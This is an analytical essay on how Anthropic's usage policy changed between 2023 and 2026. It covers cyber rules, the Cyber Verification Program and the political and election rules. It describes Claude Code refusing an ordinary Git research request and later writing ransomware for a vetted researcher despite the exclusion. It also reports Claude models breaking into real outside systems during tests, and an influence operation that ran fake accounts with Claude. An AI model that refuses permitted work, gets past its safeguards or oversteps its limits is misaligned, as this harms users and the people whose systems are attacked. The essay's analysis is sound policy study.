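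The rules for users also don't apply to Anthropic's own testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models were also running without the usual cyber safeguards.

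### Authorized research and the Cyber Verification Program

Stronger safeguards also interfered with legitimate security work. Helton (2026), a security researcher, described one case in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April 2026 he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Claude Code refused, with a message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy, and directed him to the Cyber Verification Program.

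Anthropic had introduced this program with its model Claude Opus 4.7 to give vetted security professionals adjusted safeguards. It approved Helton within days for "dual-use" work, meaning work that can serve defense or attack, but told him he still could not do things like write ransomware. He then got Claude Code to write it, and concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's experience, but the safeguards erred in both directions, blocking an apparently ordinary request and later allowing one that Anthropic had expressly excluded.

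Anthropic addressed the problem in the policy itself in its 2026 text. It added "Without Authorization" to the section's heading, which makes the owner's permission relevant to the whole list. It also exempted research, testing and tool development if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorization, or is working within an authorized bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy (a company's published rules for reporting flaws, often without payment). The work must also be legal.

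The exemption matters most for the rules on malware and denial-of-service attacks. These are the only two of the section's eight items that don't mention authorization, so without the exemption they would prohibit a security team from building harmful code to test its own defenses.

Permission under the policy doesn't switch off the safeguards. Researchers whose work Claude blocks still have to apply to the program, which Anthropic rebuilt in October 2026 with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets them out as follows:

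| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | Up to 25 |

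The program makes a claim of consent somewhat harder to fake. Applicants verify their identity. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic still relies on the company's word about individual tests, but it now knows who is vouching for them. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign would have had to pose convincingly as a company, in addition to writing a convincing prompt.

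Anthropic can refuse applicants even when their work is legal. An earlier version of its page, from October, listed possible reasons, including a main business outside defense or customers that are primarily military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organization with the US government. Security firms need further approval before using the program for clients.

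The policy and the program are not fully consistent. The policy lets a bug bounty hunter test a company's app, but the program offers individuals only Defense Access, and writing exploits falls under Red Team Access. The research exemption also appears to let a shop flood its own website with traffic to see how much it can handle, but the program prohibits denial-of-service attacks at every access level.

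The exemption also applies only to its own section. The fraud section of the 2026 text bans content for phishing and makes no exception for authorized tests, though many companies send their employees fake phishing emails as training. A company could reasonably argue that a drill on its own staff isn't fraud, but it would have to base that argument on the section's heading.

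## Political content: from a general ban to a ban on deception and targeting

Anthropic tightened its political rules before it loosened them. In September 2023, its bans on "political advocacy or lobbying" and on targeted campaigns around elections and referendums applied only to businesses. The rules for everyone covered disinformation and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which usually means groups of accounts that hide who runs them. A resident could use Claude to write a leaflet in favor of a new town library without breaking any of these rules.

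In *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (February 2024), Anthropic described the ban in broader terms than the policy used, saying it didn't allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns. The company was being cautious because generative AI was relatively new, and it expected people to use AI that year in ways developers had not foreseen.

In June 2024, Anthropic moved the ban into the Universal Usage Standards and specified what it covered. Nobody could use Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", to solicit votes or donations, or to influence officials on legislation and regulation. As Anthropic said, the update gave "greater clarity" on what counted as lobbying and campaigning. It also extended the written ban from businesses to individuals, which made the library leaflet a violation.

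The words "issue or position" made the ban broad enough to cover a blog post calling for stricter rules on electric scooters. The lobbying clause covered even a truthful letter from a charity asking a transport regulator to require wheelchair ramps.

Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes how the company enforced the ban before that November's election. Besides its usual automated monitoring and human review, it modified prompts on Claude.ai, audited how customers used its programming interface and suspended accounts in some extreme cases. Claude could produce only text, which Anthropic considered a safeguard against deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people).

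### The 2025 rule

When Anthropic replaced the ban in August 2025, it said the old approach had been appropriate given the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content to democratic processes. It still took those risks seriously, but it was responding to users who complained that the ban blocked legitimate work. Anthropic didn't name these users or say how many there were. Their complaint is easy to believe, because policy papers usually end with a recommendation, which is a form of advocacy when the issue is political.

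Anthropic also said that its policy had "historically" prohibited all lobbying and campaign content, but the written ban had applied to individuals for only fifteen months when the 2025 update ended it.

The new section, "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities", contained eight items. Most dealt with deception:

- false information about candidates, parties, policies or voting
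- content designed to mislead voters, including synthetic media of political figures
- lobbying with fabricated facts
- political movements that misrepresent their source or size, a practice known as astroturfing
- automated messages to voters or officials, sent at scale, that conceal their artificial origin

Other prohibitions covered interference with voting and attempts to scare people away from the polls. The June 2024 text had already banned false voting information and disruption of vote counts, so these prohibitions mostly stated existing rules in more detail.

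The remaining item prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". This kept part of the old ban in place for political campaigns, but it may have been a new restriction for nonpartisan groups. For example, a charity that used each person's data to tailor a nonpartisan reminder to vote arguably complied with the June 2024 text but not the 2025 text.

Anthropic's ban on "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity" was hard to apply, because every campaign solicits votes systematically and the clause gave no way to tell when this becomes harmful.

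### The end of the targeting ban

In the 2026 text, Anthropic dropped the targeting clause and the phrase about vote solicitation, and shortened the heading to "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes". It called this "refocusing" its elections section and said it had refined its political restrictions in every version of the policy. A history of revisions is a weak reason for dropping this particular rule. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it wanted to prohibit political activity that was "misleading or invasive". Targeting is objectionable mainly because it is invasive, but the 2026 section deals with deception, intimidation and disruption.

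Some press reports missed the loosening. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, led with a new rule against mistreating Claude, and the article's summary described Anthropic as tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. Anthropic announced the new rules before the vote on 3 November, but they took effect nine days after it, so the earlier targeting ban applied throughout the campaign. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори*, presented the bans on election interference as new, although Anthropic had prohibited it since at least June 2024. Rijo did report that campaigns no longer face a "blanket" ban on personalized targeting.

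Other sections of the policy still limit how a campaign can use personal data. Anthropic bans violating privacy law and collecting private information without permission. It also bans targeting people without their consent by monitoring their online activities or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". A campaign would probably violate that rule if it gave Claude a voter's old social media posts to find out what frightens her, but probably not if it used only her age and district from a public voter roll.

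A separate privacy clause forbids building profiles of people to sell or disclose without their agreement, but only when this is done "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Because honest campaigning is no longer prohibited, the clause doesn't stop a data broker from using Claude to build voter profiles for honest campaigns.

### The section on deceptive campaigns

Anthropic loosened its rule on targeting but tightened its rules on deception. The 2026 text has a new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which applies to commerce as well as politics. For example, it bars restaurants from ordering fake reviews and government ministries from running fake citizen accounts.

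Anthropic said it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and that its policy already prohibited this in rules scattered across four sections. The June 2024 text did cover the core of the new section, since it banned fake personas and fake reviews. Other parts of the new section are more specific than anything in that text. Users may not build or sell tools for such campaigns, or plant material that misrepresents its origin to change the answers of search engines and AI systems. For example, they may not set up ten websites that pose as independent and all recommend the same vitamin.

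The section also bans concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials. Suppose Claude drafts an article against a sugar tax, and a soft drink company pays a doctor to sign it. If the article is accurate but hides the payment, one could argue that the 2025 text permitted it, but the 2026 text clearly bans it.

The policy is less clear about pseudonyms. It bans fake personas that mislead people about a message's origin. An obvious pen name like "Publius", which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay used for the *Federalist Papers*, arguably misleads nobody, but an invented name that looks real might. Dissidents still hide their names for safety, and that section of the policy makes no exception for writers in danger.

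### Four political requests

| Request | June 2024 text | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion piece for a ballot measure | Banned as advocacy | Allowed if accurate | Allowed if accurate and open about any sponsor |
| Accurate letter lobbying a legislator | Banned as lobbying | Allowed | Allowed if open about any sponsor |
| Campaign message tailored to one voter's profile | Banned as campaigning | Banned as personalized targeting | Allowed if honest and within the privacy and surveillance rules |
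| Automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin | Banned as impersonating a human | Banned | Banned |

Both newer texts ban false information in political contexts, with no exception for honest mistakes. Language models sometimes invent facts, so a user could break this rule by putting an invented statistic into a letter to a senator without checking it. Anthropic is unlikely to suspend anyone over one wrong number, but lobbyists should still check Claude's figures.

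The 2025 ban on personalized political messages based on individual data set no minimum scale, though Anthropic surely had large voter databases in mind. If a volunteer asked Claude for a note urging a cousin to vote for a school levy, and mentioned that the cousin teaches at the school, the ban covered that note too.

The June 2024 rules banned a candidate's automated campaign calls even if the caller introduced itself as an AI. The 2025 text probably allowed calls with that disclosure, though its vague phrase about vote solicitation could be read to prohibit them. The 2026 text allows them and requires the disclosure.

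### Ordinary speech and mass persuasion

The best argument for the narrower rule is that the old one prohibited things citizens are supposed to do, such as writing to a representative or arguing for a ballot measure. Most people who do these things aren't deceiving anyone. The ban was also harder on small groups, because a large trade association can pay professionals to write its letters, while a tenants' group may have only one volunteer with limited time.

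The argument for keeping a broader rule is that persuasion can do harm without lies. A campaign could use Claude to write to 100,000 voters, telling retirees about its plan to protect pensions and young workers about its plan to cut the taxes that pay for them. Each message could be accurate, but no voter would see both, and journalists and opponents would struggle to notice the conflict between them. Before language models, most campaigns couldn't afford to write a separate message for each voter.

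Deception is harder to detect than a topic. A classifier can usually recognize that a letter is about a tax bill, but it can't determine from the text whether the nurse who signs it exists, or whether one firm ordered two hundred similar letters through two hundred accounts. Anthropic has the same difficulty verifying claims of consent to security testing. But the topic ban had unclear cases too, because someone had to decide where policy analysis ended and advocacy began.

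On balance, the 2025 change was an improvement, because it removed a restriction on a great deal of harmless speech and kept the rules against manipulative methods. The case for dropping the targeting ban is weaker, because the complaints Anthropic cited in 2025 were about research, education and writing, none of which requires a voter's personal profile. A narrower clause, limited to targeting at scale, would have allowed a volunteer to tailor a letter to a cousin and still restricted a campaign that tailored 100,000 letters.

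### Influence operations in the threat reports

The influence operation described in Anthropic's March 2025 threat report took place while the general ban was in force. A commercial operator ran more than a hundred fake social media accounts for several clients. It used Claude to write some of the content and to decide when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The operator mostly promoted moderate political views over a long period. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

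This case supports a rule against deception. Moderate opinions are harmless in themselves, and the misconduct was inventing the people who held them. The June 2024 text prohibited the operation both as political advocacy and as the use of fake personas, so Anthropic could have closed the accounts without the general ban. The ban didn't deter a paid professional, but one operation can't show how many less determined people it did deter.

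In its September 2026 report, Anthropic devoted about forty pages to influence operations, slightly more than to cyber operations. These cases came to light under the 2025 text, after Anthropic had lifted the general ban, but the timing doesn't show that lifting it caused them. The operators included state propaganda institutions, whose fake accounts and news sites were prohibited before and after the change, and Claude had become much more capable in the meantime. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and said they weren't typical of misuse, so their number is weak evidence of how common such operations are.

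Outside readers face the same limit. In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, a Brennan Center for Justice analysis, Tisler (2026) drew on reports from technology firms and independent monitors and described those reports as offering "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics.

### The April 2026 tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports three tests of whether Claude follows the election rules in practice.

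| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 harmful and 300 legitimate single requests | Appropriate response: Opus 4.7, 100%; Sonnet 4.6, 99.8% |
| Simulated influence operations over several turns | Appropriate response: Opus 4.7, 94%; Sonnet 4.6, 90% |
| Autonomous influence operations, with safeguards and training | Latest models refused nearly every task |
| Autonomous influence operations, without safeguards | Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks |

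In the first test, Anthropic counted helping with campaign content as correct, though much of that content would have violated the June 2024 policy. The test therefore shows that Claude can separate plainly harmful requests from plainly legitimate ones under the new rule, but not whether the new rule leads to less harm than the old one.

The simulated operations are closer to real misuse because the tester spreads a scheme over several messages, as a manipulator would. Sonnet 4.6 responded inappropriately about one time in ten. This is some evidence that deception is harder to catch when each step looks innocent, although the test left out the extra monitoring that Anthropic runs on its public models.

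In the autonomous test, a model had to plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. Anthropic removed the safeguards in one version to measure what the models could do, and concluded that even the two strongest would still need substantial human direction. In 2024 Anthropic had justified its general ban by saying the technology was new. Two years later it had evidence of a specific danger and was relying on safeguards to contain that danger.

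None of the three results covers targeting. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether its systems would help with "voter profiling and targeting tactics". Its April 2026 account mentions no such test, and its summary of the election rules omits the targeting ban, which was still in force.

Anthropic also measured political bias. This matters more now that Claude is allowed to write advocacy, because a biased model could give one party's campaigns better arguments than another's. On a test of even-handedness, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and data, so others can repeat the test. Three outside organizations are also working with the company on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

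### Political use of Claude in 2026

In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that violated the election rules about 0.002%.

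That last figure is reassuring but rests on very few cases, since 0.002% of 250,000 is five conversations. It also covers only Claude.ai, the consumer app, while someone running a hundred fake accounts would more likely connect software to Claude through the programming interface. The figure counts only violations that Anthropic could recognize, and a request for a letter to the editor looks the same whether the user plans to sign it or publish it under an invented name.

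Political use rose sharply as the 2026 midterms approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that two years earlier, under the general ban, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use and rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The new rule probably explains little of the difference, because the older figures cover all of Anthropic's products in every country over several weeks, while the newer ones cover only Claude.ai in the US on the busiest day.

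Most people also asked for information that the old ban had allowed, such as how to register to vote or where candidates stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's usage data, likewise found that users sought information more than recommendations. Voters asked for help deciding more often in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. That advice comes from Claude itself, so a rule about what users may write hardly affects it.

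All these figures date from the period before 12 November, when the ban on personalized targeting was still in force. At its current pace, Anthropic will have revised the policy again by the next national election in the United States, in 2028.
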